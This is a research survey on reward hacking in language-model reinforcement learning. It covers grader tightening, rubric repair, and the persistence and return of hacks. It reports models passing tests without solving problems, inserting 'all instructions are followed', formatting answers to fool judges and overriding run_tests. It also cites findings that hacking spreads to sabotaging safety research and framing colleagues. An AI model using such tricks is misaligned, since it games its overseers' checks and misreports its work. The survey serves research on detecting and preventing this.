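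2. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 responses from the previous batch, two from each of 16 groups. Labels show which ones scored above their group's average. The model looks for faults that the reward model appears to favour.
3. If it finds a fault in at least two groups, it writes a description that a judge can check on a single response. The system adds at most one new penalty per round and discards any that repeats an existing one.
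4. A smaller model checks every response against the current list, and each fault it finds subtracts 0.5 from the reward.
5. If none of the sampled responses shows a fault any longer, the system removes that penalty.

Here, the new information about correctness comes from the large model's own judgments of quality. Adding a penalty makes the grader stricter until the penalty is removed. In the fiction run, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25, later removed, and added back at step 45.

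Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on counselling and on fiction, with and without the penalties. They measured quality with separate benchmarks, scored from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for fiction.

| Training reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Fiction, best | Fiction, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
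| Reward model with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The reward model gave higher scores to the policies trained without penalties. By the end of training, about 60% of their counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all their stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and scored the benchmarks, which could favour Dynalize, but two other judges found gaps at least as large on counselling.

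An alternative is to repair the reward model. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs, each with a high-scoring response that had none of the listed faults and a response to the same prompt that had at least one. They added these to the original pairs, which numbered about 30,000, and trained a new reward model. A policy trained on the new model alone failed in the same way. Its counselling score rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing.

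Dynalize with the new reward model again did better than the reward model alone, and most of the faults it found were new. Many of the original faults had made replies too long. One new fault was curt replies, such as "Night.", with no warmth or reference to what the person had shared. The retraining may have overcorrected, though the paper doesn't test this.

### Planned and responsive tightening

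With a planned rubric, nobody has to detect hacking during training. But designers must write the criteria in advance, and few would think to include one against the word "galactic". Dynalize can respond to such a fault only once it is visible. Replies that began with "Okay" became more common as quickly with Dynalize as without it, until a penalty covered them.

Rare faults are likely to be missed for some time. Suppose a fault appears independently in 10% of responses, and the model that reads the samples always notices it. In each round, the chance that the fault appears in at least two of the 16 sampled groups is about 84%. For a fault in 1% of responses, the chance is only about 4%.

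CARE compares the two approaches most closely. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with two partial versions of the method. One only sharpened criteria, using differences between the policy's answers and the reference answer, and the other only repaired criteria the policy had exploited. With sharpening alone, the policy improved quickly at first, but its win rate against the reference answers peaked around step 200 and then declined. With repair alone, the win rate stayed steady but levelled off lower. Only the combination kept improving through all 300 steps.

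| Rubric during training | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2.0 | 81.2 |
| Sharpening only | 9.3 | 81.1 |
| Repair only | 5.3 | 82.9 |
| Both | 10.7 | 83.9 |

Sharpening depends partly on what the policy currently writes, so we still lack a test that compares a fixed schedule with responsive penalties on the same task. Repair also depends on accurate detection. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of CARE's repair decisions when the judge had a reference answer, but with only 67.1% when it didn't.

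Designers can also look for faults in a rubric before training. *Rubricon* (2026) generates responses designed to satisfy a rubric, turns the defects it finds into new criteria, and removes criteria that evasive answers can meet. *RubricArmor* (2026) also repairs rubrics before training and treats this as a complement to changes during training. *AMARIS* (2026) combines the two approaches during training and labels each update as a defence, a curriculum advance or maintenance.

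### Strict about the task or about its wording

Even a strict rubric can leave some qualities of an answer unmeasured. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with an accurate judge. A panel of three stronger models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

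The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward a response for containing something made up 90.2% of the weight, while those that check correctness or rule something out made up 8.6%. Adding more facts to the rubric would require more content without checking whether the rest of the answer is true. Criteria of the first kind also make up 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench, so some of the gains that Motwani and colleagues report there may reflect fuller answers rather than better ones.

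A more accurate judge helps with only part of the problem. With a weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in medical training and 65% later. With the accurate judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Overall quality still fell, but by 0.95 points instead of 2.26.

A judge can also miss plain errors despite detailed instructions. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) used GPT-4o to compare answers to factual questions with reference answers. The long grading prompt included worked examples and rules about numerical tolerance, hedging and typos. In one of 16 training runs, Qwen3-4B learned to add headings, bullet points and "Key context" sections. On 150 questions from a benchmark not used in training, the judge marked 31.3% of Qwen3-4B's answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer.

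Five repeats of the grading gave nearly the same result, so this wasn't random error. Su then had GPT-4o add similar formatting to the untrained model's answers without changing their content, and their score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The judge was already biased toward this formatting before training, and the model learned to exploit it in one run. The rules were strict about borderline answers, but they didn't make the judge use the reference answer reliably.

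The policy in *AdvancedIF* learned a cruder trick, adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. Two extra criteria that had the judge check for such tricks solved the problem in those experiments.

Su replaced the long prompt with five lines that ask only whether the answer means the same as the reference, and hasn't seen the problem since. This is weak evidence that shorter prompts are safer, because Su also made the judge's output less random and limited its length, and because the original problem was rare. If the new prompt were just as easy to exploit, there would still be about a 36% chance that 16 more runs would all look normal, and it would take 47 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Su reports "many more" runs but not how many. A more direct test would be to reformat the untrained model's answers again and grade them with the new prompt.

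## Whether behaviour learned under the lenient grader persists

Learning to pass tests without solving the problem may still affect a policy in three ways after the switch to a stricter grader. In the sorting exercise, the policy might keep writing the constant program even though it no longer receives any reward for it. It might stop, but start again within a few steps the next time the tests are weak. Or it might stop permanently but learn new things more slowly, for instance because its outputs have become too similar for training to compare.

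Each possibility needs its own measurement. The hack rate after the switch shows only whether the behaviour continues. To find out whether the behaviour returns quickly, researchers have to bring back the lenient grader. To detect slower learning, they have to compare the policy on a new task with one that was never trained under the lenient grader.

### A grader switch partway through training

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) made the first two measurements in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a coding model, on competition problems. Their lenient grader ran an incomplete set of tests with three known gaps, each of which let a program pass without solving the problem. Their true grader ran the complete set. Both gave credit for the share of tests passed. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 with the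 lenient grader and less than 0.1 with the true one.

Under the lenient grader, the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12% as hacks became more common. Hacks made up 25% of programs by about step 164 and levelled off near 65%.

The researchers also tested whether the model could explain the gaps. At each stage of training, they showed it the same hacks and asked whether each program solved the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of hacks for which all three answers got at least 4.

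At about step 180, when the hack rate was 40% and the probe score 0.74, the researchers made copies of the model and continued training them with different graders. They didn't tell the model about the change.

| Grader after step 180 | Hacking afterwards | Final probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient grader, unchanged | Rises toward about 65% | 0.78 |
| Two of the three gaps closed | 49% to 61% through the remaining gap | – |
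| All three gaps closed | – | 0.73 |
| True grader | Falls to 3% | 0.71 |
| Random rewards | 4% to 7% | About 0.15 |

Under the true grader, hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%. Programs that passed both graders recovered toward 49% of the total, so the model hadn't lost the ability to solve the problems. But the probe score stayed at about 0.73 for most of this period. The true grader scored only programs, so the reward didn't discourage the model from retaining information about how tests can go wrong.

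In another copy, the researchers brought back the lenient grader after 80 steps with the true one. Hacking climbed from 3% to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original run.

### Why hacking returned so quickly

Comparing 22 steps with 164 exaggerates how unusual the second rise was. In the original run, hacking rose mostly over the last 60 of about 200 steps, so going from rare to 25% probably took only about 25 steps the first time too. The second time, the model skipped the long period before hacking began to rise quickly.

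Hacking also returned about as fast as it had fallen. It fell from 40% to 6% in 20 steps, a change of 2.35 in log-odds, and rose from 3% to 25% in 22 steps, a change of 2.38. The two rates were closer than in the sorting exercise, where the ratio was 4.5 to 1, probably because this model still solved many problems when the grader changed.

The few remaining hacks may be enough to explain the return. At a hack rate of 3%, about 39% of groups of 16 contain at least one hack for the lenient grader to reinforce, compared with about 0.16% at a rate of 0.01%. Strict training was also removing hacks more slowly by then, since a grader can penalise a behaviour only when the policy produces it. After the first 20 steps, halving the hack rate from 6% to 3% took up to 60 more steps.

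Beigi and colleagues put more weight on the information about the gaps that the model retained, and they have some evidence that it mattered. When they removed the patterns of internal activity associated with high probe scores, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy in a separate test fell only from 61% to 59%. The probe score also predicted later hacking in the original run, where checkpoints with under 5% hacking but high probe scores averaged a hack rate of 37% twenty steps later. However, retaining this information doesn't determine how often a model exploits the gaps. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had the highest probe score of all the models tested, 0.82, but its hack rate of 48% was lower than those of the other models given the same kind of instruction tuning.

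Fast relearning also occurs without hacking. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) found that a model relearned old associations faster than it learned new ones. Relearning was also faster than learning a different answer to a question the model had already been trained on, so familiarity with the question didn't explain the result.

Training with random rewards was the only change that brought the probe score back to about 0.15, its level before hacking. Beigi and colleagues conclude that consistent rewards preserve the knowledge and inconsistent ones let it decay. But random rewards could also have lowered the score by making the model worse at answering questions in general.

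The experiment also lacks a copy of the model trained on the true grader from the start and then exposed to the lenient one. That copy would already be good at the task and familiar with the format, so it might find the lenient grader's gaps in far fewer than 164 steps. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of the quick return came from earlier hacking and how much from ordinary progress in programming.

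### Closing two of three gaps

A designer who tightens a grader may catch some shortcuts and miss others. Beigi and colleagues simulated this by closing two of the three gaps, training a separate copy of the model for each gap left open. After 60 steps, hacks that used the open gap made up 49%, 54% and 61% of programs in the three copies. These were 85% to 91% of all hacks, so the total hack rate was above 50% in every copy, higher than before the researchers tightened the grader.

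The model's programs began to use the remaining gap more 12 to 17 steps after its scores for explaining that gap rose. A designer who asks the model to explain gaps during training could therefore get some warning, but only about gaps the designer already knows well enough to ask about.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulations of legal and economic rules. Over 100 rounds, the system added a patch each time a model found a loophole. The best scores levelled off early, but the number of loopholes kept growing. Many patches ruled out a particular wording but not the underlying trick, and later outputs often used the same trick in language that seemed to comply. A stricter grader can therefore change how a shortcut looks without removing it.

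### The timing of the switch

Beigi and colleagues switched graders late, about 16 steps after hacking had become established and 80 steps after the pass rate on the complete tests had peaked. A good tightening schedule would switch around the peak, when the model had learned a good deal about the problems and hacking was still rare. The model's answers about how a hack could pass the tests only began to improve at about step 103. A switch at step 100 might have left much less hacking to return, but the study didn't test one.

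The result may also depend on the model, since all the switches used the same 14-billion-parameter one. In the original training without a switch, a 1.5-billion-parameter version reached a hack rate of only 8% and a probe score of 0.10, so it had little to unlearn. The researchers also built the three gaps themselves, so they could close them completely and count every use. With an ordinary test suite, measured hacking could fall to 3% because the policy had moved to a gap nobody was measuring.

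### Shortcuts learned from examples

A model can also learn a shortcut before reinforcement learning begins. Developers often start by fine-tuning the model to imitate example answers, and they commonly use a grader to choose the examples. If that grader is a permissive test, some of the examples will be hacks.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, measured the effect with an arithmetic puzzle. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also pass the test without solving the puzzle. They collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were hacks that nobody had asked o4-mini to produce.

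The researchers trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the resistant models on the collected answers and repeated the reinforcement learning. Hack rates were close to zero after fine-tuning, but rose to between 80% and 90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B during reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to hack, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

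With the hacks removed from the examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a hack rate near zero throughout reinforcement learning, even though the test could still be fooled, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles. This is strong evidence that the few hacked examples caused the hacking. In a further test with small models and 2,000 examples, hacking generally began later when 5% of the examples were hacks than when 10% or 20% were.

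The grader stayed lenient in these runs, so they show how a nearly invisible habit can grow but don't test whether it survives tightening. Khalifa and colleagues came closer to testing that in another experiment, which started from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Hacking stayed below 20%, larger reductions worked better, and the model kept getting better at solving the puzzles. A hack still earned more than an honest failure, which may be why some hacking remained.

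The hacking also spread to other programming tasks. The researchers tested the models on HumanEval, showing them some of the tests and hiding the rest. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's programs that passed the visible tests, a monitoring model judged 3% to be hacks before any of this training and 38% after it. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one of the two models that had learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, the share rose from 4% to 41%. The models used different tricks from those in the puzzle, so they had learned something more general than one way to pass one test. After training with the largest reduction in the reward for hacks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's share was 15%.

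### Failed attempts that return

A shortcut can also disappear for a while under a grader that never changes. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on programming problems with a grader that the models could fool. The same sequence appeared with both models in each of five runs:

- For about the first ten steps, the models often tried to pass without solving the problem, but most attempts failed.
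- From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with limited success.
- After that, they returned to hacking with a method that worked, and hacks soon made up most of their outputs.

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because honest attempts earned too little. When they used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still did. Wu and Tang then limited the number of correct programs that could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking.

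If a designer tightens a grader too soon, the new grader may reward almost no honest attempts. If it still has a gap the model can exploit, the few hacks that get through may provide most of the learning signal. The low success rate that made the designer want a lenient grader then also makes hacking more likely to return. If the new grader has no such gap, the low success rate slows learning but does not lead to hacking.

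A drop in hacking is also weak evidence that a model has unlearned it. In Wu and Tang's runs, the model made mostly honest attempts for about 15 steps just before hacking became dominant.

### Effects outside the graded task

Some effects of a lenient grader may appear in situations that the later grader never scores. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) was an early study of this. According to the summary in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), language models that learned hacks that were easy to discover went on, without further training, to more serious ones, including tampering with their own reward. Standard safety training didn't prevent this.

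In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models in coding environments with exploitable graders. The models that learned to hack the graders also reasoned about harmful goals and sabotaged safety research in other settings. Wu and Tang cite this work as evidence that deceptive behaviour can persist after training.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the spread from hacking to other behaviour. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that the model could pass only by hacking. They then placed it in unrelated situations, such as one where it could benefit by framing a human colleague. Misconduct rose only in the runs where the model had learned to hack. The rise largely disappeared when they told the model during training that hacking was acceptable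 in that setting, although it still hacked.

They also tried to prevent the spread by first training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to describe hacking favourably, but after learning to hack it behaved worse than models that hadn't seen the documents. Its combined misconduct scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

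Jose and Stastny didn't switch to a strict grader after the hacking, so their experiment doesn't show whether tightening would reverse the wider effects. There is reason to doubt that it would do so reliably, because a strict code grader lowers the reward for programs that don't work but doesn't score how the model treats a colleague. Any improvement in that treatment would have to come as a side effect of better programming.

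Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied the opposite sequence in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They first trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations, then used reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded hacking. The models still learned to hack on new coding tasks of a similar kind. On a set of short text tasks unlike the coding ones, however, they hacked less than a model without the earlier training. Later rewards seem to have overridden the old behaviour most on tasks that resembled those used in reinforcement learning. Even outside those tasks, an unrelated preference instilled by the earlier training often weakened.

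### Early experience and slower learning

The idea that early training can make a neural network harder to improve comes from experiments that did not involve lenient graders. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained image classifiers on half of a dataset and then continued training them on all of it. With one common architecture and training method, accuracy on new images was 74.4% after this two-stage training, compared with 78.0% for a network trained on the full dataset from the beginning. Both networks fitted their training images equally well.

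Even a few passes through the first half caused damage. Ash and Adams largely repaired it by shrinking all the network's parameters toward zero and adding a little random noise before the second stage. The labels in the first half were correct, so neither errors nor leniency caused the damage.

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues found a related effect in simulated robots. They define primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. In an extreme test, they let a four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on those points, and then resumed normal training. The robot still hadn't recovered after almost a million further steps.

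In a second test, the researchers took the stored experience of a robot that had failed because it updated its networks too often, and gave it to a newly initialised robot. The new robot learned quickly from the same data, so the first robot's later experience wasn't the problem. Periodically resetting the networks while keeping the stored experience also helped. Over a set of movement tasks, resets raised the average score of one standard method from 501 to 656, excluding the best and worst quarters of runs.

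Later work on similar robots, *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), found that most of the loss of plasticity, or the ability to keep learning, occurs very early in training. The robots' reward function stayed the same throughout, so these experiments give no direct information about starting with a lenient grader. The finding also may not carry over to GRPO. The study measured the network that predicts rewards, which GRPO doesn't have, and Nikishin and colleagues' methods reused old experience many times, while GRPO samples new outputs in every round.

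### Plasticity in language models

Early evidence of plasticity loss in language models was limited. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that one earlier study found severe loss in a model with fewer than a million parameters, trained on synthetic text, and that another used a single-layer model.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, tested a larger model in a more realistic sequence. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for either 2 or 32 passes through the data, then used reinforcement learning on both versions. Before reinforcement learning, the 32-pass version was slightly more accurate on a standard benchmark, at 15.8% against 15.2%. But its next-token choices were much less varied, with an entropy (a measure of randomness) of 0.024 against 0.184. It then improved much less from reinforcement learning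 than the 2-pass version did.

The cause was too much fine-tuning, not a lenient grader, but the experiment suggests that a policy's accuracy at the moment of a switch is a poor guide to how much it can still learn. Liu and colleagues recovered much of the lost improvement by averaging the heavily trained model's parameters with the original model's and resetting the neurons that contributed most to its overconfidence.

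*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) is the nearest test of how past rewards affect later learning. Schulz trained pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B on a game in which the model answers A or B twice. One copy usually earned a reward when it gave a particular sequence of answers. The other received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. After 64 updates, both copies learned a similar game with new symbols.

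In all eight pairs, the copy whose rewards had depended on its answers learned the new game faster than its twin, which had received meaningless rewards. Its expected reward, averaged over several points in training, rose by 4.02 percentage points more. A follow-up included copies that had received no reward. The copies with meaningful rewards beat these by 3.81 points, while those with meaningless rewards learned about as fast as the copies without any. The difference between the twins therefore came mainly from the benefit of meaningful rewards.

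The copies had come to give different answers, so differences in practice could explain part of the gap. Schulz therefore ran a second experiment in which the copies trained on the same prewritten answers and received the same number of rewards, with only the placement of the rewards differing. The copies with meaningful rewards again learned a new task faster, this time by 8.67 points.

Schulz suggests that noisy graders may slow later learning, because part of the reward is unrelated to the answer. A lenient grader is different, because its errors depend on the answer. If Schulz's result extends to this case, a lenient stage might leave a policy quicker to learn something new. But Schulz used small models and an artificial game, and trained no copy with a lenient grader.

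### Loss of variety

A policy can also become harder to improve because its outputs lose variety. Comparing pass@1 with pass@k for a large k is one way to detect this. If pass@1 rises while pass@256 falls, the policy has become more reliable on some problems but no longer solves others even occasionally.

This can happen with a grader that checks for the correct answer throughout training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

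They attribute the fall to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model's true success rate on a problem is one in eight, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is (7/8)^256, or about 10⁻¹⁵. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it keeps making the most common kinds of answer more common. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) likewise finds that reinforcement learning gives too much weight to problems the model solves early, which reduces the number it can solve overall.

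Fine-tuning can remove more variety than reinforcement learning does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared versions of a model at different stages. Fine-tuning removed 62% of the original diversity in a version trained to reason at length and 38% in a version trained to follow instructions. A version that went straight to reinforcement learning lost 7%. A designer who skips the lenient stage and fine-tunes on examples instead may therefore lose more variety than the lenient stage would have removed.

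The details of the training algorithm also matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) trained a model on random rewards and found that its outputs could become either more or less varied, depending partly on whether the algorithm clipped large updates. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that methods designed to keep outputs varied also leave a model better able to learn later tasks. So if a policy becomes rigid after a lenient stage, the cause may be the algorithm rather than the grader.

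None of these studies tested early leniency as a cause. The more direct evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes, and it is mildly reassuring. Li and colleagues switched from partial credit to all-or-nothing reward on coding problems and saw no lasting harm. The outputs of Motwani and colleagues' fiction model stayed more varied with a growing rubric than without one. But no easy shortcut took over during the lenient stage in either study, and a loss of variety seems most likely when one does.

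A proper test would train some copies of a model with a lenient grader and others with a strict one until they all solved the same share of problems, then train them all on a new task with the same strict grader. Some of the lenient runs should stop before a shortcut spreads and others well after. If only the runs that stopped later learned the new task slowly, the cause would be the spread of the shortcut rather than leniency itself.

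## Getting an early learning signal without loosening the grader

Loosening a strict grader is one way to get an early learning signal. The success rate also depends on the problems and the policy, so a designer can raise it without changing the grader.

| Method | What the designer changes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problems | The set of training problems | Related problems that the policy sometimes solves |
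| Problems of middling difficulty | Which of the available problems to train on | An estimate of the success rate on each problem |
| Replay | The outputs in a rollout group | At least one past success |
| Fine-tuning on examples | The policy, before reinforcement learning | Correct solutions from people or another model |

Using easier problems differs from making the grader lenient because a strict grader still rewards only right answers, while a lenient one can reward wrong answers to hard problems. The remaining risk is that the policy learns a method that works only on the easy problems.

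### A search task with no successes

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a task that their model never solved. The task uses a star-shaped graph, in which ten branches lead out from a central node. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, sees a list of which nodes connect to which, and has to write out the ten-node path from the centre to a given node at the end of a branch. The grader rewards only the exact path. Ordinary training with a version of GRPO got nowhere, as one would expect. Three methods that might have helped with rare rewards also failed:

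- VinePPO gives each step of an answer credit for raising the chance of success. It estimates that chance by having the policy finish the answer several times from before and after the step.
- Progress rewards work in a similar way, but a separate model, called the prover, finishes the answers.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning trains the policy to get at least one of several attempts right, which encourages it to vary its answers.

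VinePPO and progress rewards still depend on the strict grader, so if every continuation fails, every step gets zero credit. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore tried provers that could solve the task 65% and 85% of the time. With the stronger prover, more than half of the steps received some credit, but the policy still failed, and its answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters. They suspect that the provers worked too differently from the policy. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning produced similar repetition. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model stopped the repetition but didn't produce any successes.

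All four methods worked on a small graph with three branches, which the model could already solve about 20% of the time. A simple programming error is therefore unlikely to explain the failures.

Making half of the training graphs easier, with five branches of five nodes each, let the model learn to solve the hard graphs with ordinary training and an unchanged grader. A model trained only on the five-branch graphs solved about 65% of the ten-branch ones, so most of the necessary skill carried over.

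Even part of that skill would be enough to start learning. A policy that follows a branch to its end without mistakes but picks the branch at random finds the right path one time in ten. With groups of five outputs, the size Prakash and Buvanesh used, about 41% of groups would then have mixed rewards.

### Easier problems that don't help

Other easy graphs didn't help the model solve the hard ones. When half of the graphs had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. When half had five branches but the destination was next to the centre, the model learned to look up the answer in the list of connections. In both cases the average reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. The grader correctly rewarded these answers, but the methods behind them didn't work on the hard graphs.

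When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all three kinds of easy graph with the hard ones in equal parts, the model learned to solve all four kinds. They didn't need to predict which problems would teach the right method, which may be difficult.

Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in the HAS puzzles, which their model had learned to solve after a warm-up on pass rate. As an alternative to the warm-up, they trained the model on three basic families of puzzle, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on HAS. The intermediate families were about equally difficult:

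- In REGEX, the factory accepts a tape if its colours match a pattern. After training on this family, the model went on to solve nearly all the HAS puzzles.
- In COMPR, the factory reads the tape as a binary number, with blue as 1 and red as 0, and accepts it if the number is large enough. After training on this family, the model's success rate on HAS stayed low.

HAS also involves finding a pattern in a sequence of colours, so REGEX gave practice in the relevant skill. COMPR was no harder but required a different skill, a difference that a designer can't see by ranking problems only by success rate.

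### Replaying past successes

When successes are rare, a designer can save and reuse them. Sun and colleagues tried this on HAS after the warm-up. Whenever a puzzle came up again, they included up to three of its most recent correct programs in the rollout group.

If 16 new programs all fail and the group includes one saved success, that success gets an advantage of +4. Each puzzle came up about once every 15 steps, so a single lucky program could contribute to training many times.

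With replay, the sudden jump in the model's success rate came earlier, but the model then improved more slowly than without it. Sun and colleagues think this is because an earlier version of the policy wrote the saved programs, while GRPO is designed to learn from the current policy's outputs. They also tried showing the model the tests it had failed and letting it continue. This could also make the jump come earlier, but it made training less stable.

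Replay can't supply the first success. In this experiment, replay came after a lenient warm-up, so the result doesn't show that replay can replace leniency. A designer who tightens the grader during training would also have to regrade the saved outputs, since some might no longer pass.

An older method, hindsight experience replay, lets an agent learn even when every attempt fails. It treats each failure as a success at a different goal. For example, a robot hand that misses its target has still reached some other point, and can learn from the attempt how to reach that point. The method is harder to apply to code, because a faulty program may not be a correct solution to any problem worth learning to solve.

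### The cost of credit for each step

Credit for individual steps can provide a useful signal once the policy sometimes succeeds, but it takes a lot of computation. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* measured how much in 1,668 training runs with six small models. Its main step reward cuts each solution to a mathematics problem at five points and has the model finish the solution four times from each point. If one of the four continuations from the start of a segment is correct, and three of the four from its end are correct, the segment gets a credit of 0.5.

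These continuations took up 91% of all the tokens that the model generated. With the same number of tokens, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates and the step reward allowed only 50. The comparison therefore depends heavily on what the researchers hold equal:

| What both methods receive | Accuracy with the step reward, compared with ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|
| The same number of updates | 1.5 points higher |
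| The same training time | 7.8 points lower |
| The same number of generated tokens | 14.3 points lower |

These figures are for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Using one continuation per cut instead of four reduced the deficit at equal tokens to 6.8 points. In a separate experiment, none of four variants of the step reward beat ordinary GRPO with equal training time. The closest two were 1.1 points behind.

The models could already solve some of these mathematics problems, so ordinary GRPO had a learning signal. On the hard graphs, neither GRPO nor step credit from the policy's own continuations had one. These experiments suggest little use for this kind of step reward, because it can't start learning without successes, and when there are some, the same computing power is better spent on more updates.

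### Choosing problems near one half

The same study tested a way to strengthen the signal with less compute. Before each update, the system drew 24 candidate problems and predicted the model's success rate on each one from the model's internal activity after reading the problem. It then trained on the six problems with predictions closest to one half and two others chosen at random. Selecting problems this way required no extra generated tokens.

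With the same number of tokens, accuracy rose by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The other four models showed no significant gain on the standard set of problems. Choosing at random from the same 24 candidates didn't help, so the gains came from the selection method.

Choosing problems with a solve rate near one half produced more groups with mixed rewards, but their share rose by 8 to 19 points even in settings where accuracy didn't improve. The average difficulty of the candidate problems predicted the accuracy gains better than this increase did. The gains appeared mainly when the model was likely to fail most of the candidates, in which case choosing those nearest one half means choosing the easier ones. The same rule selects harder problems when the model is likely to solve most of the candidates.

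The researchers tested this by aiming for a predicted success rate of 25% instead, which moved training toward harder problems. The gains disappeared, and accuracy was 2.8 points lower on Qwen3-0.6B and 1.0 point lower on Qwen2.5-1.5B than when they aimed for 50%. Five of the six predictions they recorded before running the experiments were correct. The sixth was that Llama-3.2-1B would improve, but it did not improve significantly.

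Selecting problems mostly helped early in training. When Qwen3-0.6B trained for twice as long, the lead over ordinary GRPO fell from 1.9 points to 0.5. Doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO raised that model's accuracy as much as selecting problems did. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary GRPO came within half a point of problem selection when its learning rate started at double the usual value and fell to zero. Adjusting the learning rate is therefore worth trying before building a system to select problems.

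### Answers outside the box

The study also compared a strict answer checker with a lenient one. Models that solve mathematics problems usually use a formatting command to draw a box around their final answer. The strict checker accepted only boxed answers, while the lenient one also accepted the last number in the response if nothing was boxed.

Some models trained with the lenient checker gradually stopped boxing their answers. In one experiment, the two checkers' accuracy scores differed by more than ten points in 49 of 408 evaluations. When the researchers trained the affected configurations with the strict checker, the gap never exceeded ten points in 2,196 evaluations, and accuracy was no lower. The models could already box their answers when training began, so accepting unboxed ones brought no benefit.

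### Difficulty, order and hacking

Easier problems can also make a flawed grader less dangerous, because honest attempts earn more reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could pass by writing its own version of `run_tests`, a function the grader called. They compared training sets of the same size whose problems the model initially solved 20%, 38% or 49% of the time.

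All runs on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest. Hacking also began, on average, about 70 steps later on the easiest set. Training for another 400 steps on that set made little difference, so the easier problems seem to have done more than postpone hacking.

The size of the effect is uncertain. With ten runs per set, chance would produce a gap as large as 100% versus 60% about 9% of the time. Also, Wong and colleagues counted a run as hacking when hacks outnumbered correct answers, a threshold that is harder to reach when correct answers are more common.

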